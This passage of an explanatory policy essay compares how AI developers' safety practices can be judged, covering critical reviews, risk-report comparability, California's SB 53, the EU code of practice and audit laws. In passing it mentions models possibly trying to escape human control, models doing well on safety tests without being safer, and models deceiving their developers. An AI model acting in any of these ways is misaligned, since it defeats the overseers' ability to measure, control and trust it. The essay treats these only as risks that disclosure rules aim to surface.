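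Counting critical reviews would repeat the mistake of counting insider accounts. There are now at least three such reviews of Anthropic and probably none of DeepSeek, but METR could criticise Anthropic's reasoning only after Anthropic had written it down and shared it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's safety culture relatively strong but still inadequate. The reviews are compatible with both claims, but only the second follows from them, because they don't compare Anthropic with other developers.

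Companies' risk reports are hard to compare even when they are detailed. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could cleanly verify or disprove. She adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that a model may have learned to do well on the tests without being safer. One company's "low" risk rating may therefore mean something different from another's.

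### What companies have to report

New laws should make part of this evidence more uniform. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its main duties apply to developers that use very large amounts of computing power and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

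SB 53 makes the matched question about safety reports much easier to answer. A large developer must publish its report by the time it releases a model, so anyone can compare the two dates. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law doesn't set a minimum amount of testing, though, so meeting the deadline doesn't show how long testers had.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send regulators a framework and a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They also agree to report serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

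| | What the public can read | What mainly goes to officials |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety frameworks; reports on new models, with some redactions | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use |
| EU code | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where the code requires them | Full frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents |

The most useful material for comparing safety cultures is in the right-hand column. California exempts incident reports from public records requests. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly summary, but it will be anonymised and will combine the companies' reports. If it gives a total of 11 critical incidents, readers won't know whether one company reported all 11 or several reported one or two each.

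The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. In California it mostly covers deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Many of OpenAI's 19 cases probably wouldn't qualify. A company that reported only what SB 53 requires could therefore have the same problems as OpenAI but a much shorter record, even in the state's confidential files.

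The EU code and SB 53 also cover developers unevenly. When the EU code opened for signature in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the AI Act but can demonstrate compliance in other ways, which may make its documents harder to compare with the others'. None of the three Chinese developers was among the first signatories. They may also fall below SB 53's threshold for computing power, and outsiders can't easily check whether they do.

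Audits could reveal more than self-reporting. The Institute points to Illinois's SB 315, which requires independent audits. An auditor who visits every covered company doesn't depend on employees coming forward or managers cooperating, so audits could find problems at companies that have never had a leak. Their value for comparisons will depend on how much of each audit the public can read and whether auditors ask every company the same questions.

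Congress could also replace the state rules. A draft federal bill by Anthropic, which leaked in autumn 2026, would have overridden much state law, according to Mowshowitz. A single national standard might make comparisons easier than several state ones do, if it required at least as much disclosure.
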